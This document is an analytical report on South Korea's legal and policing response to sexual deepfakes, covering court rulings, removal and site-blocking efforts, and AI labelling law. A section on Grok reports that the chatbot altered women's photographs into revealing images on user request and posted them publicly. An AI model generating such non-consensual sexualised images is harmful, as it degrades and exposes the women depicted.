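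Undercover investigations rose by 246 percent in the first six months of the 2026 campaign, according to 장. If the comparison is with the same months a year earlier, as is usual in police releases, part of the increase is due to the change in the law, because police could not yet investigate undercover in cases with adult victims during the earlier period. The increase still suggests that provincial police quickly began using the new power themselves instead of leaving it to a few specialists.

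The number of investigations does not show what each one produced. Undercover work can take months to identify one suspect, but it lets an officer see what chat members do, which a request to Telegram does not. An IP address identifies an account, but it does not show whether the person behind it posted fakes or only read the chat.

### The detection software

Since 2024, police have used deepfake detection software, which estimates whether a video or picture has been manipulated. Its developers trained it on 5.2 million items, and police had used it in 1,636 investigations by August 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), which summarises a Seoul Economic Daily report. Officers also examine the video and the suspect's devices forensically and look for signs of which AI tool produced the image.

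This software can't have led to most of the 419 arrests of early 2026, although the police presented them as a result of it. It can detect a fake video but not identify who made it, and in most cases the victim already knows that the picture is fake because she never posed for it. Police recorded 1,827 deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, more than the total number of investigations in which they had used the software since its launch.

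Telling fakes from real footage matters more when the victim is unknown or the suspect disputes what he has. Investigators who seize thousands of files have to separate fakes from secretly filmed images, because different articles apply. If a video shows a child, they need to know whether a real child is being abused and needs to be found. A man who says he thought a video was real may be harder to believe if the file on his phone carries traces of the program he used to make it.

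On 15 October 2026, the National Investigation Headquarters announced an expansion of its response to AI fakes. 김 (2026), in *딥페이크 성범죄물 반드시 잡힌다…경찰, AI 조작물 대응 강화*, reports that police are funding research on a version of their detection tool that also examines voices and text, and on forensic methods for tracing how someone made and spread a fake. Specialist AI analysts will join provincial headquarters, and local detectives will receive more training. The plan also covers investment fraud and voice phishing, which rely mainly on a convincing synthetic voice and where detection should be more useful than in a school case.

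The software also needs constant updating. Detection programs are less accurate on images made with methods that were not in their training data, as 박 (2026) explains in *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야*, and new ways to evade them appear soon after each improvement. A court should therefore be wary of a result that declares an image genuine. The tracing methods in the October plan look like the better investment, since detection alone can't find the maker.

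### The officer at Dongdaemun

In December 2025 police in Busan obtained a court's permission to investigate, under a false identity, a Telegram room where members were sharing deepfakes. An investigator followed the conversation for several months and identified one of the distributors as a serving police officer in the traffic division of Dongdaemun Police Station in Seoul.

Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that police searched the officer's belongings in August 2026 with a warrant that mentioned three fakes. On his devices they found about 5,600 illegal images and videos, including some 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of exploitation material and 1,300 secretly filmed videos. They believe that between March 2022 and July 2026 he used AI applications to make more than 400 fakes of people he knew, and that he also secretly filmed women and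 distributed dozens of fakes in Telegram rooms. He was detained on 16 September and has reportedly confessed. 채 (2026), in *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속*, gives his rank as *gyeongjang*, the second lowest in the Korean police, and lists possession of deepfakes among the charges.

He had joined the force in April 2024, two years after the first of the alleged offences. Before that, police had investigated him for a similar offence, and prosecutors had given him a suspended indictment.

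The 2024 amendments allow prosecutors to charge him over fakes he only made or kept for himself. They also allowed police to use a false identity in the room without having to show that its victims were children. Starting from the three fakes they knew about, police found thousands of files.

It also shows the risk of suspending an indictment. Doing so makes sense for a first offender who admits what he did, especially a young one, because a conviction can affect him for life. But it works only if he stops offending. If the reports are right, this man either began again after prosecutors suspended his indictment or had never stopped, and a police force with access to his record still employed him. It isn't clear whether recruiters missed the earlier case or knew of it and thought it did not matter. Either would be a failure, but the second would be worse because the force was asking women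 to report such crimes to it at the time.

One man's case doesn't show how often people reoffend after a suspended indictment. The authorities could find out from their own records by counting how many people given one for a deepfake offence reoffended. A low rate would strongly support the policy. Prosecutors have more reason to check than before, because most suspects since 2024 are young enough that a second chance is the normal response.

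### Can arrests show that the law deters?

Police said early on that the crackdown was working. Reports of deepfakes fell from an average of 17.57 a day in the week of 7 to 13 September 2024 to 2.86 a day in late October, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* attributed the slowdown to active arrests.

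The timing better fits another explanation, that the September peak came from victims reporting older crimes during a national scandal and would have passed whatever the police did. Even at the low point in October, reports came in faster than the 1.85 a day of the months before the scandal, and they then rose again. Between 26 October and 28 November police received about 130 reports, or 3.8 a day, and in the year to October 2025 they recorded five deepfake offences a day. The yearly figure includes fakes of minors and cases that police opened themselves, so the increase is smaller than it looks, but there is no sign in these numbers that the crime kept declining after the arrests began.

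Arrests in South Korea rose and then fell, but the fall doesn't look like successful deterrence because KCSC was receiving more fakes at the time. A law that works well should produce the same pattern, with arrests rising as the risk of getting caught grows and falling once would-be offenders notice. But arrests can also rise because a law is failing to deter people, and they can fall because offenders have moved to an app where police can't see them or because detectives are busy with something else.

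Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters offenders more than the length of the sentence. The 80 percent clearance rate covers only offences that police know about. If the Education Ministry's survey of November 2024 was right, some 50,000 pupils in four school years had been victims of a fake at some time. Police solved 1,462 deepfake offences in the following year, for victims of all ages, which is about 3 percent of that number. Even if the survey exaggerated the problem tenfold, the share would be less than a third. The comparison is rough, since the survey covers several years of harm and the police figure only one, but it suggests that boys who make fakes usually aren't caught.

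A further rise in the clearance rate would add little to the risk offenders face, because most victims never report. Even if police solved every reported case, most offenders would still go free. Changes that make reporting easier would probably raise the risk to offenders more than better detection software would.

The ministry could measure deterrence directly by repeating the 2024 survey with the same wording and the same school years. This would show whether fewer pupils had become victims in the past year, regardless of how many had told the police. It would cost very little compared with a twelve-month national crackdown. It would also be a fairer test of the police, whose arrest totals go up when victims trust them enough to come forward.

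## 2025 to 2026: how the courts read the new law

Prosecutors could win convictions for fake sexual imagery of minors under the Youth Protection Act, which carries much heavier penalties than Article 14-2. In November 2020 the Seoul Eastern District Court sentenced a 34-year-old man to four years under that Act and other laws for making and selling nude composites of underage members of a girl group, according to Lee's *30s Sentenced to 4 Years for Nude Photos and Composites*. In August 2025 the Supreme Court made such convictions harder to obtain.

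### A real face on another body

The defendant in case 2024Do17801 had made pictures from photographs of a girl under 19. Some showed her face on the body of an unidentified woman, and others were altered photographs of the girl herself. Prosecutors charged the defendant with making exploitation material and, in case that failed, with making false video material under Article 14-2. In November 2024 the Seoul High Court convicted only under Article 14-2, and the prosecutors appealed.

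Under the Youth Protection Act, exploitation material can show either an actual minor or a representation clearly recognisable as one. On 14 August 2025, the Supreme Court held that a girl does not appear in a picture as an actual minor if only the face is hers (대법원, 2025). An actual child must take part in the sexual act. A composite or deepfake is an image of the child that its maker created, however real the face. The court relied on the history of the definition and on the legislature's distinction between actual children and representations.

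A fake can count as a representation if the person it depicts in a sexual act is clearly recognisable as a child. Judges must consider the picture as a whole, including how old and physically developed the person in it looks, her real age and identity, where the picture came from, how it was made, and its setting. The Supreme Court agreed with the High Court that none of the pictures in this case qualified.

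The judgment does not explain which condition the pictures failed to meet, so its effect on other cases is unclear. If they failed because the body was an adult's, most fakes made from adult pornography will not qualify either. If they failed because they showed no sexual act, a video might qualify. Even a still picture might, because the Act's list of sexual acts includes exposing the body in a way that would cause an ordinary person sexual shame. Since real age and identity count, a fake that circulates with a girl's name and school should also be more likely to qualify than the same picture without a caption.

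The law on real recordings is much stricter. In Supreme Court case 2025Do7992, decided the same day, another division of the court held that if an actual minor appears in a sexual recording, it does not matter whether she looks like a minor, whether she agreed to the filming, or whether the maker meant to keep it private.

The distinction has a basis in the statute's text, and a five-year minimum makes most sense for someone who abuses a child in order to record it. The argument against the distinction is that the girl in a fake is also a real child, and everyone at her school can tell who she is. The court put her fake in the same legal category as a drawing of an imaginary child, even though such a drawing harms no particular person.

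A prosecutor who can't show that a fake is clearly recognisable as a child has to use Article 14-2 instead. The maker then no longer faces a five-year minimum sentence, and makers, buyers and viewers can all be sentenced to a fine. Sentences under Article 14-2 can be short even when there are many images. In September 2026 a court gave an international student 18 months for making more than 1,100 fakes of colleagues (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*).

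Most suspects are teenagers, and the ruling makes a 15-year-old who creates one crude composite of a classmate less likely to face a charge far too heavy for what he did. But it also benefits an adult who makes hundreds of fakes of schoolgirls, and Article 14-2 has no higher penalty for fakes of minors. The National Assembly could solve both problems by creating an offence for fakes of identifiable minors, with a penalty between that of the heavier charge and that of Article 14-2.

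### The buyer in Cheonan

A court can fall back on Article 14-2 only if prosecutors included it in the indictment or add it later. On 8 June 2026 the Cheonan branch of the Daejeon District Court acquitted a man in his twenties who had paid 20,000 won, about $13, for pictures that joined the faces of female celebrities to other women's naked bodies. According to Herald, prosecutors had charged him with possessing exploitation material because they considered the celebrities underage.

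The court said the pictures were merely images made from the victims' faces, with "no room" for treating them as exploitation material. It added that membership of an idol group did not make it common knowledge that a singer was under 19, and that the composites were so poor that people could easily recognise them as composites (지, 2026, *10대 아이돌 알몸 합성사진 구매한 20대... “완성도 떨어져” 무죄*).

The "no room" remark goes further than the Supreme Court, which had said that some composites can qualify. The point about age is stronger, although prosecutors could have answered part of it with the singers' dates of birth. Poor quality is the weakest reason, because the Supreme Court did not list realism among its factors and a crude picture of a 15-year-old can still be clearly recognisable as one.

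The obvious alternative charge was Article 14-2(4), the 2024 offence of buying, possessing or viewing a fake. It applies whatever the victim's age, and its text does not require a convincing image. The judges said only that they could not punish the man under the statute in the indictment, so the acquittal does not mean buying such pictures is legal.

The date of the purchase may explain the prosecutors' choice, but neither Herald nor 지 gives it. Before 16 October 2024, buying a fake was a crime only if the fake counted as exploitation material. If the man bought and deleted the pictures before that date, prosecutors had no lesser possession charge to bring. If he still had them afterwards, they could have brought one because of a judgment the Supreme Court gave less than six weeks before his acquittal.

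### Files saved before October 2024

On 16 December 2024 investigators seized files from a man who had been storing secretly filmed images since 2014 and sexual fakes since 2019. Some of the fakes used the faces of women he knew at university. He had saved all the files by the end of 2020. Prosecutors charged him with possessing both collections, along with more serious crimes. In December 2025 the Gwangju High Court acquitted him of both possession charges. It reasoned that he had begun to possess the files before possession was a crime, so prosecutors had to prove that he had since done something new to keep or strengthen his control over them.

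The Supreme Court rejected this in case 2026Do541, 대법원 (2026), on 30 April 2026. Possessing a file means having it under one's control and keeping it there. The court treats possession as a continuing offence, a single crime that lasts from the moment someone knowingly takes possession until their control ends. A new law can't apply to possession before it took effect, but it does apply to possession that continues afterwards, even if the owner never touches the file again.

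| | Filmed images | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 113 | 195 |
| Saved between | 14 December 2014 and 15 May 2020 | 5 May 2019 and 21 December 2020 |
| Possession became a crime | 19 May 2020 | 16 October 2024 |
| Not punishable | up to 18 May 2020 | up to 15 October 2024 |
| Punishable | 19 May 2020 to 16 December 2024 | 16 October to 16 December 2024 |
| Length of punishable period | almost 4 years 7 months | 2 months |

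The man had kept his oldest fake for more than five and a half years, but a court can now convict him of possessing it only for the last two months. No court could convict him of making it under Article 14-2, because he made it 13 months before that article first took effect. The Supreme Court sent the whole case back to the High Court because the possession charges were legally tied to the others.

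The Supreme Court had already called possession a continuing offence in 2022Do15319, a 2023 case about exploitation material. The defendant had kept the files from May 2019 to August 2020, and the court applied the stricter law of June 2020 to him. Possessing exploitation material was already a crime when he saved the files, and the Assembly had only changed the terms of the offence. Possessing deepfakes of adults was not a crime before 16 October 2024, so the court had to divide the period of possession at that date.

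Under the ruling, prosecutors do not have to show that a suspect opened, copied or moved an old file after the law changed, which would be difficult. They only have to show that he still had it. The time limit for prosecution should also not start to run until he gets rid of the file. He could have deleted it before the offence took effect, which weakens the objection that the ruling punishes a man for doing nothing. The objection is stronger for someone who has forgotten what is on an old phone in a drawer. The judgment requires knowledge at the start of possession but does not cover forgetting.

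The man also argued that his sentence was too heavy. The Supreme Court could not consider this, because Korean law allows that ground of appeal only for sentences of ten years or more. The court can settle what the deepfake offences cover, but in most cases the trial and appeal courts decide the sentence.

### Does a fake have to be nude?

Article 14-2 applies only to material in a form that could arouse "sexual desire or shame", wording that critics consider too vague. On 11 September 2026 the Seoul Southern District Court applied the article to pictures without nudity. A 53-year-old district office employee had taken a colleague's photograph from the office's organisation chart, used generative AI to make it look as if they were a couple, and posted the results on his social media profile four times.

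A district office employee in his fifties, who had used AI to put a female colleague's face into pictures and posted them on social media as if the two were a couple, argued that the pictures were unlikely to cause sexual shame and that he had not intended them to. The judge answered that Article 14-2 is not limited to exposed bodies and can cover clothing tight enough to show the body's shape. She fined him 5 million won under that article and 1 million won for defamation, although prosecutors had asked for ten months in prison (박, 2026, *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형*). She counted his mental illness, his clean record and his admission of the basic facts in his favour.

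The text of Article 14-2 supports her, since it does not mention nudity. But the colleague objected at least as much to his publicly presenting them as a couple, and defamation fits that wrong better than a test based on her clothes. Taken far enough, this reading could make many unkind edits sex crimes.

A year earlier the Hongseong branch court had acquitted a man in his forties who posted a composite of a woman in her underwear with her personal details, because the picture did not explicitly show sexual parts or acts, according to KBC Gwangju Broadcasting's *속옷 차림 女 합성 사진·신상정보 SNS 올린 40대 '무죄'* (2025). The two decisions may not conflict, because explicitness is part of the test Korean courts use for obscenity, and the Hongseong prosecutors may have charged him with distributing obscene material instead of distributing a fake. If they did, it was probably the wrong charge, as in Cheonan.

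### Naming the victim before she goes to the police

Offenders who post fakes of women they know often add a name, a school or a telephone number. Article 24 of the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act forbids publishing details that identify the victim of a sex crime. In case 2025Do7058, prosecutors charged a defendant under this article as well as over fakes and filmed images. On 4 September 2025, the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on the Article 24 charge and left his convictions for the images in place (대법원, 2025).

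Paragraph 1 of Article 24 bars officials who work on an investigation or trial from revealing who the victim is. Paragraph 2 bars anyone from publishing the details of "the victim under paragraph 1". The court reasoned that such officials exist only once an investigation or trial has begun, so a victim under paragraph 1 must be someone whose case has reached that stage. The article's history supported this reading. The rule for officials dates from 1994, and the Assembly extended it to the general public in 2006 by referring back to the same victims. The court said that protecting every victim of a sex crime would stretch a criminal statute against the defendant.

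This leaves women without that protection when they need it most, because people usually post a fake before the woman in it knows about it and can report it. Even after she has gone to the police, prosecutors must prove that the person who published her details knew he was exposing a victim of that kind. A stranger who copies a post from a chat room can plausibly say he did not know.

Minors have better protection. The court contrasted Article 24 with the matching rule in the Youth Protection Act, which protects "victim children and youth" whether or not there is an investigation. The Assembly could give adults the same protection by deleting the reference to paragraph 1. Until it does, prosecutors can try charging defamation, which added 1 million won to the fine in the district office case.

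### Fakes without an original, and pictures side by side

The refusal to stretch a criminal statute matters for the two gaps in Article 14-2 that 백 and 박 identified. A man who uploads his colleague's picture to a program clearly edits a photograph of her, as the article requires, but if he types a famous singer's name into a program that learned her face from its training data, he has not edited anything himself. 백 and 박 expect offenders to use this second method more often to escape the law, and point out that the harm is the same and that the result can be used for blackmail just as easily.

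Prosecutors could argue that the program processed the photographs from which it learned the singer's face. That would be risky before a court that reads criminal statutes as narrowly as the Supreme Court did in the case about victims' names. If the argument fails, the remaining offence is distributing obscene material online, which carries up to one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won and does not cover a man who makes and keeps such an image without distributing it.

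Minors are also better protected on this point. A "representation" under the Youth Protection Act does not require an original photograph, so after the August 2025 ruling the same test applies to a generated image of a girl and a composite of her.

The other gap concerns posts that set a woman's ordinary photograph beside a stranger's sex video. On 12 June 2025, the Supreme Court decided a case on a related problem, threats made with sexual images under the law as it stood before July 2023 (2024Do14039). It held that the images must exist, though the offender need not show them, and that they must be of the person he threatens. If they show somebody else, he commits only an ordinary threat.

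The judgment was not about Article 14-2, but it suggests that courts will consider whose body is in an image rather than who viewers think it is. It also means that the blackmailers who frightened pupils in 2024 with fakes that did not exist probably fell outside the heavier offence. A woman named in a side-by-side post can complain of defamation, but that is not a sex crime. The stranger in the video may be a victim of secret filming or unauthorised sharing.

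Han Min-kyung, whose study of judgments 백 and 박 summarise, proposes a new offence built on a person's right not to be sexually objectified against her will. This would cover both gaps, because it would apply however the offender objectified the victim. But it would also make the boundary of the crime even less certain than the "desire or shame" test does. A narrower amendment could add images that depict an identifiable person, by whatever method, and posts that present someone else's sexual image as the victim's. As of early December 2026, the Assembly does not appear to have passed either change, and the Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled directly on either gap.

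### Damages for fakes that nobody shared

Many women never find out whether anyone else has seen the deepfakes made of them, and two Seoul courts have reportedly awarded compensation for that uncertainty. The only detailed account appears to be *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough*, a Korean Law Demystified blog post based on an article in the legal newspaper Law Times, so the details are less certain than those of the Supreme Court cases.

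According to the post, a man used a Telegram bot in mid-2024 to make eight fake videos of one woman and saved them on an external hard drive. There was no evidence that he showed them to anyone. A criminal court had already sentenced him to five years in prison. That was then the maximum for making fakes, barring habitual or multiple offences, so his conviction probably covered more than these eight videos.

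The Seoul Eastern District Court ordered him to pay the woman 12 million won, about $7,800, on 8 July 2026. On 28 May the Seoul Central District Court had ordered him to pay another victim 8 million won. Both courts accepted the findings of the criminal trial without requiring the women to prove them again. They held that living with the knowledge that the videos could spread at any time was already harm, so the women could win damages even if the videos had not spread.

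Trial judgments do not bind other courts, but if other courts agree, the most important effect may be on evidence. A victim would need to prove that a fake existed, which a police search can establish, and not that it had spread, which she may never be able to show. She would still need the police to find the man first.

The sums are small compared with the cost of long treatment or an interrupted career, and a man serving five years may have little money. A schoolboy will usually have none, so his victim would have to sue his parents and show that they failed to supervise him. Many victims have a better chance of being paid before the criminal sentence, when the offender still has a reason to settle.

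## 2025 to 2026: removing images and regulating AI services

Images can stay online after an offender is jailed or pays damages. In the Education Ministry's 2024 survey, more pupils wanted help with deletion than wanted a fast investigation. The support centre and KCSC are responsible for getting images deleted, but neither can compel a website abroad to remove them.

### From a victim's report to a blocked address

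A woman who finds her face in a fake video on a foreign pornography site can call 1366, the number that all the support centres have shared since the ministry reorganised them in April 2025, according to 백 and 박. Staff search for other copies, partly with the centre's own AI tools, and ask each site to delete them under threat of legal action, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026).

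They also write to search engines. These accounted for a quarter of the centre's deletion work in 2025, and illegal sites for half, according to Asiae's *Digital Sex Crimes*. A search engine can't delete the video, but once it drops the result, a colleague who searches for her name is much less likely to find it.

Most of the sites are hosted outside Korea. Of 26,658 sites the centre had dealt with, 70.8 percent used servers in the United States, 5.7 percent in Australia and 5.6 percent in the Netherlands. The centre has therefore connected its system to the reporting line of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and begun working with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Both organisations deal with the sexual abuse of children, so these arrangements do little for adult victims.

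If a victim goes to the police, the amendments of late 2024 allow the police to notify KCSC themselves. In their campaign from November 2024 to October 2025, police asked for the removal of more than 36,000 items of all kinds, about eight for every offence reported.

KCSC staff first press the service to remove the video voluntarily. Services did this 18,643 times in the first half of 2026, nearly double the previous figure (박, 2026, *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단*). If the service does nothing, the commission can issue a correction request, but foreign sites rarely comply. Kim Byung-joon, who leads the commission's team for preventing the spread of such material, told the August 2026 forum that "there is no practical way to compel them" (reported by Jung). The commission then asks Korean internet providers to block the site.

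### Why a blocked video stays online

To block a site, an internet provider in Korea checks the site name that a browser requests and refuses to connect if the name is on its list. The video stays on the foreign server, where people abroad can still watch it, as can people in Korea who use a virtual private network (VPN) to route their connection through another country. Copies can also remain available through content delivery networks, companies that many sites use to store copies of their pages on servers around the world. The operator can also register a new address, which will not be on the list until somebody reports it.

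In August 2026 the government published the results of its examination of 34,628 illegal sites that the support centre had come across between May 2018 and May 2026, according to iNews24's *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설* (2026). Of these, 6,683 were still running. Users in Korea could open 3,832 of them over an ordinary connection and the other 2,851 through a VPN, so 57 percent of the running sites were not effectively blocked. The remaining 27,945 sites were no longer running, but this is weak evidence of success because many of their operators may have moved to new addresses.

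Copyright enforcement has the same problem. 이데일리's *불법사이트 차단 3건 중 2건이 '복제판'…방미통위 "우회 차단 한계* (2026) reported that about two in three requests to block copyright-infringing sites were for copies of sites that providers had already blocked.

Operators can afford to keep moving because the sites make money. The government counted 40,686 banner advertisements, mostly for gambling and prostitution, on 1,674 of the sites. In 27 police cases since 2021, the operators of 126 sites had earned about 30.4 billion won. Technical traces suggested that 385 groups of sites each had a single operator, and some of these operators ran more than 20 sites at once.

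The government's plan of 20 August therefore targets the operators and their income. It would make opening such a site a separate offence, since courts now convict operators only as accomplices to distributing the material. It would also ban advertising on the sites and let banks freeze the operators' accounts. Police would form a special investigation team, and ministries would ask foreign hosting companies to withdraw their services. Complaints about American sites that repeatedly ignore requests would go to the US Federal Trade Commission.

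Another proposal would let the gender equality minister tell providers to block a site that keeps refusing deletion requests, without waiting for the commission to review it. The commission would also treat a copy of a blocked site as already reviewed. There is little reason to object to this second change, since a new hearing on the same site under a different name would help nobody. The minister's power raises more concern because it would let a politician block a site before any independent body had reviewed it.

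Only one proposal in the plan would remove videos from servers whose operators refuse to cooperate. The government is considering letting investigators enter illegal sites and delete the originals, and cites Australia and Britain as precedents. But most of the servers are in the United States, and Korean officers who deleted files there without permission would be acting on another country's territory. Most of the plan needs new legislation, which the Assembly does not appear to have passed by early December 2026.

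### What the removal totals count

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes that KCSC reviewed | 23,109 | 15,808 | 17,378 (January to August) |
| KCSC correction requests about fakes | 23,107 | – | 15,179 (January to June) |
| People the support centre helped over fakes | 1,807 | – | – |
| Instances of fakes at the support centre | 1,384 | 1,616 | – |
| People the support centre helped, all harms | 10,305 | 10,637 | – |
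| Deletion support by the centre, all images | about 300,000 | 318,020 | – |
| Items that large online services deleted or blocked | about 181,000 | 140,996 | – |

The two KCSC rows nearly match in 2024 because almost every review ended in a request. For the first half of 2026, 박 reports 16,179 requests about fakes, but the figure consistent with the total of 33,869 and the 44.8 percent share given for fakes is 15,179.

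The support centre helped 1,807 people in 2024, but no comparable figure has been published for 2025. The number of instances rose by 16.8 percent to 1,616 in 2025, after more than tripling in 2024. Women accounted for 1,581 of the 2025 instances.

Few of the deepfakes that KCSC reviews are on the platforms that appear most often in the news. Of those it reviewed between January and August 2026, 138 were on X and 124 on Telegram, according to Yonhap's *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물* (2026). The other 98.5 percent fell into a category made up largely of foreign pornography and file-sharing sites. Most showed celebrities. The commission's chair told the Assembly that large foreign platforms carry out about 90 percent of its requests, while Kim Byung-joon called compliance by overseas sites rare. Both statements can be right because they concern different sites, but nearly all the fakes are on the sites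 Kim was talking about. A fake that circulates among pupils in a closed chat room seldom reaches the commission.

The support centre's total of 318,000 videos and photos for 2025 counts deletion support, which includes requests that a site may have ignored, although The Straits Times wrote that the centre "pulled down" that many. 백 and 박 cite the researcher Jeon Yun-jeong, who complained in 2024 that a high share of the images stayed up. Neither the centre nor KCSC appears to publish a current success rate for deepfakes or figures on how long victims wait.

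The best published removal rate covers the services that the 2020 law requires to delete and filter such material. *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (Kim, 2026) reports that 83 of these services received 185,662 reports in 2025 and deleted or blocked 140,996 items, or 76 percent. Some of the rest were duplicates, posts that had already gone or lawful images. The government credited the 22 percent fall in deletions to the services' filters, which stopped more than a million uploads. Filters could plausibly explain fewer deletions of copies of known images, but public reports also fell by 18 percent, perhaps because the scandal had left the news.

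### The months when KCSC stopped

KCSC reviewed fewer fakes in 2025 than in 2024, but it was receiving more complaints. In the first quarter of 2025, it received 9,443 requests to remove suspected sexual deepfakes, 167 percent more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025).

Then reviews seem to have stopped. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* describes a shutdown amid political gridlock that left more than 12,000 illegal sexual images, some of them deepfakes, awaiting removal for several months. The article dates this to mid-2024, but it almost certainly happened a year later. The article also gives more than 15,800 reviews of deepfakes for January to July 2024, when KCSC had received only about 6,500 complaints, and the total for all of 2025 was 15,808 reviews. In September 2025, ZDNet Korea ran a headline complaining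 that the commission could not respond to more than 7,000 reports of digital sex crimes. If the article's dates are simply a year too early, KCSC reviewed no deepfakes between August and December 2025.

The monthly average number of reviews appeared to rise by 65 percent between 2025 and 2026, but KCSC was working for only seven months of 2025. Averaged over those months, the 2025 total is about 2,260 a month, slightly more than the 2,170 a month from January to August 2026. Some of the 2026 reviews were probably of backlogged cases, since the number fell from about 2,500 a month in the first half of the year to about 1,100 in July and August. The figures are therefore poor evidence that fakes became more common in 2026, though the volume is still several times that of 2023.

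During the stoppage the support centre could still write to websites, but when they refused, it had nobody to ask for a block. This is the strongest argument for giving the minister an emergency power. A rule that lets officials decide clear cases while seats on the commission are vacant would solve the same problem with less political risk. The commission chose to reorganise instead. In August 2026 it announced a unit for electronic review, in which members decide cases online without meeting, and said it would use AI in reviews, according to 이데일리's *마약·도박 불법정보, '전자심의'로 신속 차단한다* (2026). This will speed up ordinary cases, but it doesn't help if there are too few members to vote.

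### Twenty-three people and some volunteers

The national support centre has 46 staff, and 23 of them, all women, work on removal. If those 23 handled all the deletion support in 2025, each dealt with about 55 items every working day. That would hardly be possible without software that finds copies and files requests.

The centre's staff repeat much of their work because other people upload videos again after sites delete them. The caseload can therefore grow even if fewer people become victims. In 2025, the number of new victims fell by 10.3 percent while the number returning for further help rose by 26.3 percent. This implies that about 45 percent of the people the centre helped were continuing cases, up from about 37 percent.

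The regional centres offer different services because the 2025 reorganisation combined counselling offices with four older bodies that could already delete images, set up by Gyeonggi, Incheon, Seoul and Busan in 2021 and 2022. 백 and 박 want the four to keep this work and to connect their systems with the national one, so that two teams do not separately try to remove the same video. They also describe how a merger can reduce staffing, as when Gyeonggi placed its centre inside a larger body for violence against women in 2024 and the centre's staff fell from about 20 to 13.

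Victims also need support when images cannot be deleted. A 33-year-old member of the military told The Straits Times that deepfakes of her had circulated on encrypted apps that the specialists could not reach. The centre still helped her through the legal process and paid part of the cost of a trauma diagnosis that she could use in court. Critics in Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026) argued that the government's plans still focus on blocking and do too little to help victims recover.

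The centre's staff are employees of a public body, though press reports sometimes present them as amateur detectives. Other people have done monitoring unpaid. Team Flame entered the Nth Room chats as students, and volunteers compiled the 2024 list of schools. Gyeonggi has also recruited residents as monitors. The non-profit Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center campaigns and supports victims outside government. Its head, Kim Yeo-jin, thinks that "no amount of removal efforts will be enough" without greater gender equality.

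The state also relies on volunteers. Until 31 December 2026, the gender equality ministry is inviting the public to report illegal sites through the government's petition website, according to Insight's *정부, 불법촬영물 유통 사이트 뿌리 뽑는다* (2026). Volunteers can notice a new address before officials do, but watching or saving a fake has been a crime since October 2024, and Article 14-2 makes no exception for people who do so to report it. Prosecution is unlikely because Korea's general criminal law excuses justifiable acts. Still, a student repeating Team Flame's work today would have to save illegal images as evidence and trust prosecutors to accept her reasons. An official scheme that told volunteers to send in addresses and keep no copies would protect them.

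### What a label can do

The AI Basic Act, Korea's first general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 31, a company that offers a generative AI product must tell users beforehand that the product uses AI and must label its output as AI-generated. If the output is a sound, image or video that is hard to tell from reality, the company must disclose that it is AI-generated in a way that people can clearly recognise. Artistic works may carry a less obtrusive notice.

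The labeling duty applies to companies that develop AI or build services on it, but not to people who use those services to make pictures. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Watching a sexual deepfake carries the same maximum fine and can also lead to prison.

Labels are meant to prevent deception, which is a sensible aim for a forged speech or a fake investment advertisement. Deepfakes of acquaintances are mostly made to humiliate, and "acquaintance humiliation" began with crude edits that deceived nobody. Members of a Telegram room devoted to humiliating women they know are aware that the pictures are fake, and often asked for them. A label would not make the woman in a picture feel less degraded or stop members from passing it on.

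A label would help some victims a little. Many pupils in the 2024 survey feared that people would believe a fake of them was real, and a visible mark might reassure a parent or an employer. But an offender can crop the mark out or use a foreign program that never adds one. Hidden marks, readable only by software, may be more useful, because one that survives copying would help police trace the program that made a fake. Monash Lens reports that critics think the Act overlooks harms to women such as deepfake abuse. They are right about Article 31, which only requires a label on a fake nude of a classmate, just as it does on a fake landscape.

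### Grok

A week before the Act took effect, Korea had to respond to sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and it posted the results publicly as replies.

The Korea Media and Communications Commission replaced the Korea Communications Commission in October 2025. On 14 January 2026 it formally told X to prevent Grok from leading to illegal acts and to submit a plan for protecting young people that included limits on their access, according to MLex's *X's Grok faces South Korea youth-protection demands* (2026). It also warned that sexual deepfakes made without consent are a crime, as Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026) reported.

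Accounts differ on how binding this was. Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026) describes it as an interim ruling in an investigation, while Lokmat Times' *Watchdog asks X to set up minor protection measures* (2026), a Yonhap report, quotes the commission as saying "We have asked". The legal basis matters more than the wording, because youth protection rules mainly concern what minors can see and do on a service. An age limit on Grok would not have protected an adult woman whose photograph another adult had uploaded.

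On the same date, xAI announced that users of X could no longer use Grok to put real people into revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries were pressing the company by then, so little of the change can be credited to the Korean notice. The change was incomplete, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June. South Korea does not appear to have fined or blocked the service afterward.

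The company that generated the pictures had to give the regulator a plan, but users in Korea were in a more serious position, because Article 14-2 may cover such pictures. The Seoul judge who convicted the district office employee thought that tight clothing could be enough for the article to apply. On her reading, a man who requested a bikini picture could be guilty of a sex crime.

### Services that undress people

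Korea has no statute that specifically bans services for turning ordinary photographs into nudes, and none of the measures reported from the August 2026 plan would create one. The new offence in the plan concerns sites that distribute images. Police can try to prosecute a service's operator as an accomplice, but they must show that the operator meant to help customers commit the crime. They may have a stronger case if the service's program edits photographs on request, as the Telegram programs they examined in 2024 did, because the operator is then arguably making the fake.

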